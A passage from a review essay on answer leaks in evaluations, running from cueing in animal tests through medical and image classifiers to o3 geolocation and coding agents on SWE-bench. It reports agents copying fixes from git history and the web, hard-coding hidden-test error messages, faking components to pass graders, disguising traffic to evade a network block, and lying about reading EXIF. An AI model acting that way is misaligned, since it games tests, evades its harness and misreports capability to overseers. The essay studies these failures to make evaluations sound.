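In a second experiment, a judge who knew the location watched the team during some searches and faced the wall during others. Accuracy was similar in both. DeChant and colleagues call the searches where she faced the wall double-blind, but the judge still knew the answer and was in the room. She was also a researcher who knew about unintentional cueing, and a less careful judge might have given the team more cues.

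### When a control hides a real ability

Blocking a cue can also take away something the animal needs. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs worked with two handlers. With the second, they found fewer targets, were distracted more and held their tails low more often, and three did not work at all. A handler in *Insights from the field* said that, unlike a gun, which fires the same for anyone, a dog won't work its hardest for someone it has no bond with.

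A tester who swapped handlers to rule out cueing could therefore wrongly conclude that a good dog cannot smell the target. But dogs would also do worse with a stranger if the first handler had been supplying the answers. In this study, dogs that spent more time distracted found fewer targets, which suggests that motivation was the cause, though only a further test could settle it. That test could keep the familiar handler but withhold the target's location, as in Pfungst's blind trials. The Gardners likewise left a questioner in the room with the chimpanzee.

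A broader version of this objection is that the laboratory is the wrong place to study animal minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a long debate between researchers who watch animals in the wild, where their minds evolved, and those who want to vary the circumstances and see how the animal's behaviour changes. Captivity can bring out abilities as well as suppress them, since captive apes learn to point and to use signs. Most researchers now combine the two approaches, using field observation to find behaviour worth explaining and experiments to work out what causes it.

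A dispute about human infants shows how hard it can be to tell a good control from a harmful one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, infants preferred the hindering puppet, and when the climber bounced in both, they chose the two puppets about equally often. The original study's lead researcher replied that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder for infants to see, so the control had hidden the ability. In 2024, a repeat of the original study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference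 for the helper.

The objection is legitimate, but it only means that failing a blind test doesn't prove inability. If a dog fails because the test upset it, the result doesn't show whether it can detect the scent. Its earlier successes beside a handler who knew the location are still not evidence that it can.

### Five principles for testing language models

Rane and colleagues argue that people who test language models should borrow from this tradition, and they offer five principles:

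1. Design controls as an opponent would. Researchers should think of other ways to succeed at the task and run trials that rule them out.
2. Vary the material, to make sure that success doesn't depend on a particular set of items.
3. Study the kinds of failure, not just the number, because errors often reveal how the subject was solving the task.
4. Keep behaviour apart from mechanism. Meerkats give their young injured prey to practise on, and biologists call this "functional" teaching because they do not know whether the adults understand what the pups don't know.
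5. Meet the subject where it is. A test should be hard on the theory but should not put the subject at a disadvantage for irrelevant reasons.

Their fifth principle addresses the worry about hidden abilities, and it is in tension with the first. They also recommend Morgan's Canon, an old rule in psychology against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more doubtful about favouring simple explanations by default, and holds that researchers need reasons to prefer one hypothesis to another. For answer leaks, a tester can usually find such a reason by checking whether the cue was there and what happens without it.

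A case study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A is bigger than C after learning that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Psychologists have tested animals, including rats and wasps, for this ability.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple problems with letters | 100% |
| Animal names, ranked from largest to smallest | 97% |
| Random strings of characters in place of names | 92% |
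| Animal names in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Word pairs learned from feedback | 40% |

The middle rows are the most informative about cues. A model can answer the ranked version using animal sizes learned in training, without using the statements in the prompt. Random strings remove that cue, and accuracy drops only slightly, so GPT-4o mostly didn't need it. The reversed list is a swapped-cue test because the sizes learned in training now point to the wrong answer, and accuracy falls further. GPT-4o seems to have relied partly on what it learned in training, although its results on the reversed list varied a good deal.

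The last task copied a standard animal experiment. GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one and found out whether it was right. The seven words had a hidden order, and at first the model saw only pairs of neighbours, such as the second and third. It learned each pair within three to five trials. When it then had to choose between words further apart in the order, its accuracy was roughly at chance.

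Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o, since surpassed by newer models, lacked a general ability for transitive inference. The last task can't support that conclusion, because it removed the words "bigger than", removed the list of statements and made the model learn by trial and error, all at once. Any of these changes could have caused the low score. The model's 92% score on random strings is hard to explain without some capacity for the inference, at least when the prompt states the relation outright.

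## Patient numbers, scanner marks and photo data that gave away the label

Blind trials stop people from passing on the answer, but the test material can also contain cues, such as a patient's number or the format of an image file. Most of the early cases involve classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories. A classifier is usually trained on one part of a data collection and tested on another, so a cue it picked up in training often works in the test too.

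### Patient numbers in a cancer contest

In 2008 Siemens organised the KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining contest, around breast cancer. The company supplied data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Software had marked suspicious spots in their X-rays and described each spot with 117 measurements. One task was to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. Another was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and including a single patient with cancer disqualified the list.

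Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, explain how they won both tasks, partly by noticing that the patient numbers predicted cancer.

| Patient number | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the test data. The team guessed that each range came from a different institution, perhaps a screening clinic and a treatment centre. The organisers later explained that they had combined cases from different time periods to get more patients with cancer.

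In the ranking task, adding the number range to a simple model raised its score only from 0.0834 to 0.0882, out of a maximum of 0.1. The effect was much larger on the list of healthy patients. Models without the numbers typically included a patient with cancer among the first 200 or so names, while models with them listed about 1,100 patients before including one with cancer.

Deleting the patient numbers would not have removed the leak. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict a patient's number range from the 117 measurements, using only the harmless spots. They reported AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. The measurements therefore contained information about where or when the X-ray was taken, and every contest entry probably benefited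 from it, including those from teams that never looked at the patient numbers.

In another 2008 contest, removing the answer created a cue. Contestants had to find hospital records of patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital, and the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes. If a patient had no other diagnosis, the record was left with none, which was a sure sign of pneumonia. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, estimate that this leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, while the runner-up's whole entry scored 0.83. The winning team's software reached 0.88 even without explicit information about the gap, so a team could easily have exploited the leak without knowing.

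*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) draws on contests like these to define leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". This definition depends on what counts as legitimate, just as the definition of an answer leak depends on what information is permitted. Rosset and colleagues had already pointed out that a patient number could be legitimate if it stood for, say, a region with more cancer. In the KDD Cup it was not legitimate, because a patient's group seems to have depended on whether she had cancer.

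Their rule for forecasts is to use only what was known before the outcome, but this can be hard to follow. When researchers at IBM tried to predict which companies would buy its software, they had only the companies' current websites, some of which already mentioned the product because the company had bought it.

### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays also works in hospitals whose images it was not trained on. They used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

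A network trained on chest images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 probably occurred because the first score overstated the network's skill, not because the network lost skill in an unfamiliar hospital. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, where recognising the hospital was no help. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

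A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because in a typical NIH image, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. The network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards every time. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they checked the images by hand.

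This showed that the cue was available. To test whether networks used it, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in the share of pneumonia cases that came from each of the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
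| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the marks were still in the images but no longer indicated the answer, much as Hans's questioners still moved their heads in the blind trials. The network's score at the training hospitals then fell to the level of its outside score. The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network scored at the training hospitals. Its scores in Indiana were lower in all four versions with unequal rates.

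Testing at another hospital can still miss a cue that is common to all hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube and miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Newer models still encode scanner marks. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier used current medical models' internal representations of images to identify the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 86% accuracy, and the institution from 37 with 47% accuracy. This is equivalent to Zech's hospital-naming test, but it doesn't show that diagnoses made with these models depend on the scanner.

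### File formats in tests of AI-image detectors

Detectors of AI-generated images have had a similar problem. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six common datasets and found that the real photographs had mostly been compressed as JPEGs, which discards some detail and leaves small artefacts, while the generated images were PNGs, which lose nothing. This difference was unplanned. It arose because the real photographs came from older web collections that were already in JPEG, while researchers saved the generators' output directly. The generated images also came in only a few fixed sizes, while the photographs varied widely.

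When Grommelt and colleagues compressed generated images, detectors trained on the GenImage dataset began to classify them as real. Compression might have caused this by destroying the traces that generators leave, so they also tested real photographs, which have no such traces, that had never been compressed. One detector classified 80% of these as real before compression, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression, so it was using compression as a sign of a real photograph.

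They then trained new detectors on real and generated images with the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. The new detectors used less than a quarter of the training images, but average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of detector and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another.

Removing the leak raised the average score because a detector that has learned one generator's image size will make mistakes on a generator with a different size, and relying on size can keep it from learning the real task. The leak had inflated the score where the sizes matched. When detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images were tested on Wukong, which has the same output size, accuracy fell by about 7 points after the leak was removed. The 11-point average gain isn't a measure of the leak, because the researchers changed the training images and also compressed the PNG test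 images.

The flaw still appeared in 2026. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy compression appeared to improve one detector, which makes little sense. Half of the gain disappeared when the researchers saved all the images the same way, and almost all the rest came from one generator. In response to reviewers, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that, among the images checked in one of its test sets, all the real ones shared one JPEG compression setting and all the fakes shared another. A program could have separated them by reading the file header alone. The researchers had not yet re-encoded the images and repeated the test, so the effect on their scores is unknown.

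*AIGI-26* (2026), a benchmark, strips out the embedded data, gives real and generated images the same set of sizes and saves everything as JPEG with identical settings. This is a clear improvement, but some cues may remain. Grommelt and colleagues warn that compressing an image twice leaves different traces from compressing it once, and resizing could also become a cue if only the real photographs were resized.

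### Guessing where a photo was taken

In April 2025 people began asking OpenAI's model o3 to guess where a photo had been taken, and many of its answers were surprisingly accurate. Sceptics suspected a leak, which could have happened in several ways. Cameras often store GPS coordinates in a block of data in the photo file called EXIF. A chat service may also give the model the user's approximate location or access to earlier conversations.

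The programmer Simon Willison describes a test with a photo from El Granada, his small home town in California, in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025). He had to turn off ChatGPT's memory first, because otherwise the model used his past conversations. Google's Gemini gave El Granada as its "current location context" in its answer. When Willison sent the photo to Gemini 2.5 Pro through the developer interface instead, it confidently named a restaurant in another town.

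o3's first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles off, and its second was El Granada. Willison reasoned that a model that had read the coordinates would not have started with Cambria. That is sensible as far as the coordinates go, but he later discovered that o3 also knew he was near Half Moon Bay, right next to El Granada, which might explain the second guess. He therefore tried photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, using screenshots to remove the EXIF data, and still got convincing answers.

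A filename may have leaked the answer in TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT*. The reporter downloaded a picture of a beach in Cape Verde, and o3 named the right beach within 24 seconds, citing the colour of the water and the sand. The reporter noticed only afterwards that the filename contained location information. He did not rename the file and try again, so it is unclear whether the name helped. o3 might also have recognised the picture, since it had already been published. When given screenshots, o3 failed to identify a bookshop but found the reporter's exact position in Manhattan from a restaurant sign.

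Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* blocked more possible leaks at once. The blogger Scott Alexander re-saved screenshots to clear the embedded data and flipped them left to right. Apart from one Street View image, he used old personal photos that were not online, and almost all the places were more than a thousand miles from his home.

| Photo | o3's answer |
|---|---|
| Plain on the Texas–New Mexico border | Right region, about 110 miles off |
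| Rocks near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Correct |
| Dorm room in California | Ohio, offered as a typical example |
| Close-up of a lawn in Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Brown water of the Mekong in Thailand | Ganges (Mekong was fourth choice) |
| House in Michigan | Minnesota |

None of the suspected leaks easily explains the Nepal answer. The misses also count against leaked coordinates, which would have worked as well for a photo of a lawn as for one of a mountain. But six photos chosen by one person can't establish an accuracy rate. One reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* got a spot-on answer for one photo in five and the wrong continent for another.

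Sam Patterson, a strong player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, ran a swapped-cue test on o3. He put false GPS coordinates in the photo files and reminded o3 to read them, as Willison recounts in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. o3 rejected coordinates in Bangkok because they did not fit a scene from the Andes. Patterson concluded, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, that o3 relied on what it saw and on web searches rather than hidden data. The test supports only the narrower claim that o3 did not need the coordinates and could spot absurd ones. It might still accept correct coordinates, or false ones in a similar landscape nearby. Willison also cites one user's report that o3 did read the EXIF data and then lied about it.

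More systematic tests have since routinely removed the embedded data. For *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), researchers took new photos in Seoul, kept the coordinates as the answer key and deleted them from the files. Using new photos also guards against the models having seen them in training. Some models, Gemini most of all, were less accurate at the one-kilometre level on the new photos than on the older ones. Most did better at 100 metres and at 20 kilometres, perhaps because the new photos were clearer.

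*Not Where You Think* (2026) provides the best evidence that models can locate photos from their visible content. Models could still locate ordinary photos from a worldwide set of 525 after the researchers removed the embedded data and obvious identifiers. The researchers then edited a few small details in each photo to suggest a plausible false location. Precise guesses became much less accurate, as one would expect if the models had been using those details.

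### Medical questions with the image withheld

A question about an image can leak the answer through its wording or the choices offered. The usual check is to withhold the image and measure how well a model scores without it, which gives a cue-only baseline. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with multiple-choice cases from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Newer models have since replaced those it tested.

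| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

Not all of these figures are evidence of a leak. Each case includes a short patient history, which a doctor would also use, so the history is a problem only if the score is meant to measure whether the model can read medical images.

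Gu and colleagues picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image to answer. GPT-5 got 66% of them right with the image and 38% without it, where guessing would give 20%. Replacing the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions lowered the score without images to 20%, so the original options had been helping the model answer. It might have worked out which option the others were written as alternatives to, or it might have recognised a published case from its options. The results are consistent with either explanation.

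*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, across six image and video benchmarks when they were given no pictures. The models often described the missing image in detail. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's questions contain patterns that predict the answers. It doesn't show that the other models used those patterns, since they didn't have the same training.

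GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. A tester who adds that instruction may underestimate the leak, so it is better to remove the image and change nothing else.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are also ones that every model had answered wrongly without the image, and GPT-5.1 then scored 15% on one five-option benchmark, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi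 and colleagues rightly say that these scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

A high score without the image shows that the benchmark score is poor evidence of visual skill. The model may still use the image when it has one, and fall back on other clues only when it doesn't. Swapping the image is a better way to test whether the model uses it. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept giving its old answers, nearly all of which were now wrong. GPT-5 chose the new answer about half the time, so it was using the image, though not reliably.

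*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A model given only the text scored 55%, higher than two of the five models given the image. It scored 92% on one group of questions, but every finding in that group was present, so answering yes each time would have scored 100%.

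Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B used images to a similar degree and differed mainly in what they did without one. When the image was removed, Gemma refused to answer any question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen still gave 64% of its previously correct answers. That test alone would suggest that Qwen relies on the image far less. But when the researchers substituted another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite, Gemma changed 54% of its correct answers and Qwen 48%. When the new X-ray had the same correct answer as the old one, both kept about three quarters of their correct answers.

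## Coding tests whose repositories and websites contained the fix

Researchers build the most widely used coding tests from bugs that somebody has already fixed, so an agent can sometimes find the whole answer, whereas scanner marks and file formats only hinted at the right label.

### How a fixed bug becomes a test

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, mostly on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug describes it in an issue. A programmer who can fix it offers the new code in a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. *SWE-bench* (2023) turned issues and merged pull requests from Python projects into a benchmark. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent must pass all of the hidden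 tests. Some fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

SWE-bench has several offshoots. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand, and SWE-bench Multilingual adds other programming languages. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks that tend to need larger changes.

Programmers track changes with git, a program that stores each version of a project as a commit. To set up a task, the harness puts the files from just before the fix into the working folder. But the repository also has a hidden folder named .git, which can still contain later commits, including the fix. The command "git log --all" lists them, and "git show" prints the changes in any of them. Hiding the later commits takes some care, because side branches, version tags and git's log of recent positions can all point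 to them.

In about a third of the original SWE-bench tasks that an agent running on GPT-4 solved, the GitHub issue or its comments already contained the solution.

### The history leak of 2025

In 2025 Jacob Kahn wrote on SWE-bench's public issue page that agents could read later commits. In one run, the agent noted that later versions of pytest, a testing tool, had already fixed the bug, and set out to apply the same fix.

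The maintainers replied that they had written code to remove the later history and had believed it was enough. They released new test environments without those commits and said the flaw had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, apparently all by recent models. That estimate came from a quick preliminary search, and the team then had no automatic way to check old transcripts.

IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Researchers then found that the model had used "git log" to copy the answer in 24.4% of its transcripts. The corrected score was 76.2%, only 5.2 points lower, so the model could presumably have solved most of those tasks without copying.

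### Cursor's audit of 731 transcripts

Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, published Jain's study of the problem in 2026. Jain's team built an agent to audit 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max (Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting) working on SWE-bench Pro. The team gave the agent the problem statement and the full transcript, but didn't tell it whether the run had passed. This was sensible, since telling it that a run had passed might have biased it toward finding a suspicious reason for the success.

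In 57% of all runs, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the .git folder for the later commit and took the fix from there. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

Some of the copying was blatant. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, found the commit with the fix, read it, and applied its changes with a git command. One agent found a copy of SWE-bench online that included the hidden tests and the official solution. Another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they required into its code.

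Opus seems to have retrieved the fix and still failed in at least 2% of runs, unless the auditor was wrong about them. It copied from the web in 57% of all runs, but with a score of 87.1%, runs that both retrieved the fix and passed made up only about 55%.

Jain then repeated the tests in a sealed harness. Before each run, the harness deletes the .git folder and creates a new repository with a single commit. It restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks network access except to approved package registries, which host the software components that programs depend on.

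The sealed harness cut Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and that of Opus 4.8 Max by 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the drops were mostly smaller:

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
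| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |

In the standard harness, Opus appears to have improved by 14.8 points between versions 4.6 and 4.8. In the sealed harness it improved by 6.0, so the leaks account for about 60% of the apparent progress. The rankings also changed, with Composer 2.5 falling from ninth of the 18 configurations that Jain lists for the standard harness to last in the sealed one.

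### Copied fixes that the model could have written

Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63% of the tasks it passed, but its score was only 16% lower in relative terms when access to the fixes was blocked. The drop was this small because the model could solve many of those tasks without copying the fix.

Opus scored 87.1% on the 731 tasks, or about 637 successes, and retrieved the fix in roughly 401 of them. Its sealed score of 73.0% is about 534 successes. If Opus again solved the 236 tasks in which it hadn't retrieved the fix, it must also have solved 298 of the 401 whose fixes it had copied before, or 74%. In the formula from the first section, *p* is 0.55, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.74, so the inflation is 0.55 × 0.26, or about 14 points.

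This estimate assumes that nothing changed on the other tasks, but a lower bound doesn't need that assumption. Even if the sealed runs solved all 236 and every task that Opus had failed with open access, Opus would still have had to solve 204 of the 401 to reach 73.0%. So if the auditor's labels are right, the model could solve at least half of the tasks whose fixes it had copied. Simply subtracting the retrieved successes would give it a score of 32%, which is far too low.

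*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct measurement from an overhaul of the benchmark. An unnamed leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). The 114 it failed make up 15.6% of the benchmark, close to Cursor's 14.1 points. Chance may explain a few of these failures, since agents don't solve exactly the same tasks every time.

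Faulty tasks probably also explain some of the drop. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, often because the hidden tests require something the instructions never mention. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, where the tests import a function called "get_annotation" but the issue never uses that name. An agent that copies the original fix passes, even though a correct fix under another name would fail. The leak in such a task supplies information missing from the instructions, so failing without it is weak evidence of a lack of skill.

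Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, including 141 with unstated requirements. Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 without network access and with the fixes removed from the repository history. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 79.5% on the original tasks in tests at Amazon Web Services, also without network access. The two teams used different harnesses, but the 20-point gap suggests that many of the earlier failures came from flaws in the benchmark.

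A sealed score can also be too high, since Opus 4.8 may have remembered some of the fixes from its training.

### Weak points in Cursor's design

Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, and Jain concludes that tests built on private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench, are preferable. But the study also includes findings unfavorable to Cursor's own model, Composer, which makes it less likely that Cursor published the study to flatter its product. Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study, and Jain advises against relying on its standard score.

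The auditor is a more serious concern because Jain gives no error rate for it and no comparison with human readers. The 57%, 9% and 63% figures all depend on this one AI system's judgement. The drops in score come from rerunning the tests, so they don't depend on the auditor.

Cursor's copies of the test environments predated SWE-bench's repair, so the 9% might have been lower with up-to-date ones. The repair would not have affected copying from the web, which was more common, and an agent that finds nothing in the repository history may well search online instead. Jain saw more attempts to retrieve fixes when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, so the 63% for Opus 4.8 could change with a different prompt.

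Besides the fix, the sealed harness also removed earlier commits, which programmers read to find out when and why a line changed, and cut off online documentation. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access in its own tests but acknowledges that some issues contain links or images the agent may need. Part of the 14.1-point drop may therefore come from losing legitimate help. The drop could also understate the effect of the leaks, because Jain calls the network control "best-effort" and a package registry may offer a later release of the tested project with the fix included.

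### Independent reruns

Gupta and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on SWE-bench Pro by closing only one channel, the later commit history. They kept the network off throughout and left the files and earlier commits in place. The last column of the table gives the share of runs in which the agent displayed the exact commit containing the fix and then solved the task.

| Model | Later history present | Later history removed | Drop, points | Displayed the fix and passed |
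|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 | 4.67% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 | 5.33% |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 | 0.65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 | 0.21% |

The scores of the other eight models changed by about a point at most. GPT-5.4's score dropped by less than the share of tasks in which it displayed the fix, so it too seems to have looked up fixes for tasks it could solve without them. Opus 4.6's score dropped by more than that share, probably because it read some fixes in ways that the last column doesn't count, such as printing the whole history at once.

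These results conflict with Cursor's, in which Opus 4.6 lost less than a point even though Cursor also closed the network. Datacurve, which also builds coding tests, caught Opus 4.6 copying too. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found cheating in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, accounting for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Differences in prompts and harnesses are the most likely explanation for the conflict, given what Jain saw when the instructions changed. Cursor's finding that newer models copy more is therefore hard to generalise, even if it holds within Cursor's harness.

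Results for a particular company's models also vary between tests. Datacurve never saw GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 take the fix from the repository's history, but in the AWS tests GPT-5.4 did so more often than any of the other 12 models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) documents a GPT-5.6 run that used the exact commit with the fix. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Opus 5, 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 of those downloaded the project under test. That is far below the 57% for Opus 4.8 Max, although the tasks and the harness were different.

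Gupta and colleagues also tested the effect of the prompt by telling four of Alibaba's Qwen models to read the history of every file before editing it. Qwen3.6 27B then scored 66.8%, compared with 51.4% under the usual prompt and 49.7% with the later history removed. Some of the 17-point gap between 66.8% and 49.7% may be a legitimate benefit of reading earlier commits. The team did not report results for the new prompt with the later history removed, so that benefit can't be measured separately.

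A leak can make one harness look better than another. Gupta and colleagues say their harness matches or beats most published scores, and they count Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro as a win because it scored 57.5%, against Anthropic's published 53.4%. With the later history removed, it scored 50.6%, below Anthropic's figure. Qwen3-Coder Next had a published score of 44.3%, and in their harness it scored 57.8% with the later history and 43.4% without it. However, they recommend using the clean scores for comparisons.

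*GameLogicBench* (2026), which is outside the SWE-bench family, has 72 tasks on programming the rules of video games, 20 of them based on public projects. It tested five combinations of model and harness on those 20 tasks, with and without network access. Four of the five retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with network access. With only 20 tasks, each one is worth five percentage points, so the test shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

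### Removing the fix without removing the history

Deleting the entire history, as Cursor did, is simple but makes the task less realistic. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a harness that removes only the history after the original issue and allows no network access. The software company Superconductor adopted a similar approach after finding that Grok 4.5 and Composer 2.5 agents had searched GitHub for the original pull request in 12 runs. It keeps the history leading up to the starting commit, so agents can still look up why a line of code is there. It deletes all other branches and pointers, then erases any data left unreferenced.

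*Yet Even Less Is Even Better* instead bans "git log" and "git show". Where an agent's settings can't enforce the ban, a successful run counts as a failure if its transcript contains either command. This seems a worse solution, since it fails an agent that used these commands only to read old commits and misses one that found the fix with another git command.

Agents may also try to get around network restrictions. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, Google's Gemini disguised a request to a package registry as traffic to the model's own server, the only address the harness allowed, but the harness blocked it. Closing the network did not prevent grader gaming. When agents could not download a component, some built a fake one outside the code they were submitting. Those runs passed in the agent's own workspace but failed when the testers applied the submitted code to a fresh copy of the project.

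### Tests without a public fix

Using newer bugs doesn't solve the problem, because each task still needs a merged fix to supply its hidden tests, and that fix is already public when the task is created.

Tests can avoid this problem by using private code. SWE-bench Pro has held-out and commercial task sets that are not public, as AI Engineer notes, and CursorBench uses non-public repositories. Jain argues that agents taking such tests can use the web as they would in real work, without finding a published fix. OpenAI withdrew its earlier endorsement of SWE-bench Pro, then called for benchmarks that experienced developers write for testing models.

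However, outsiders can't check private tasks. Researchers found the leaks and the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because anyone could download and rerun it. With CursorBench, they have to trust a company that also sells one of the models in the ranking.

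## Search agents that retrieved the test's own answers

A search agent can come across an answer key without looking for one. It searches for the words of the question, and the best match may be a copy of the test.

### From a search result to an answer

A search agent sends a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of links with short snippets of text. The agent opens some of the pages, reads them, and then either answers or searches again. The links themselves can contain a cue, and the pages may contain the question, sometimes with the answer below it. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent from Alibaba, was working through a medical question when it found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site. It then abandoned its own reasoning and gave the answer from the page.

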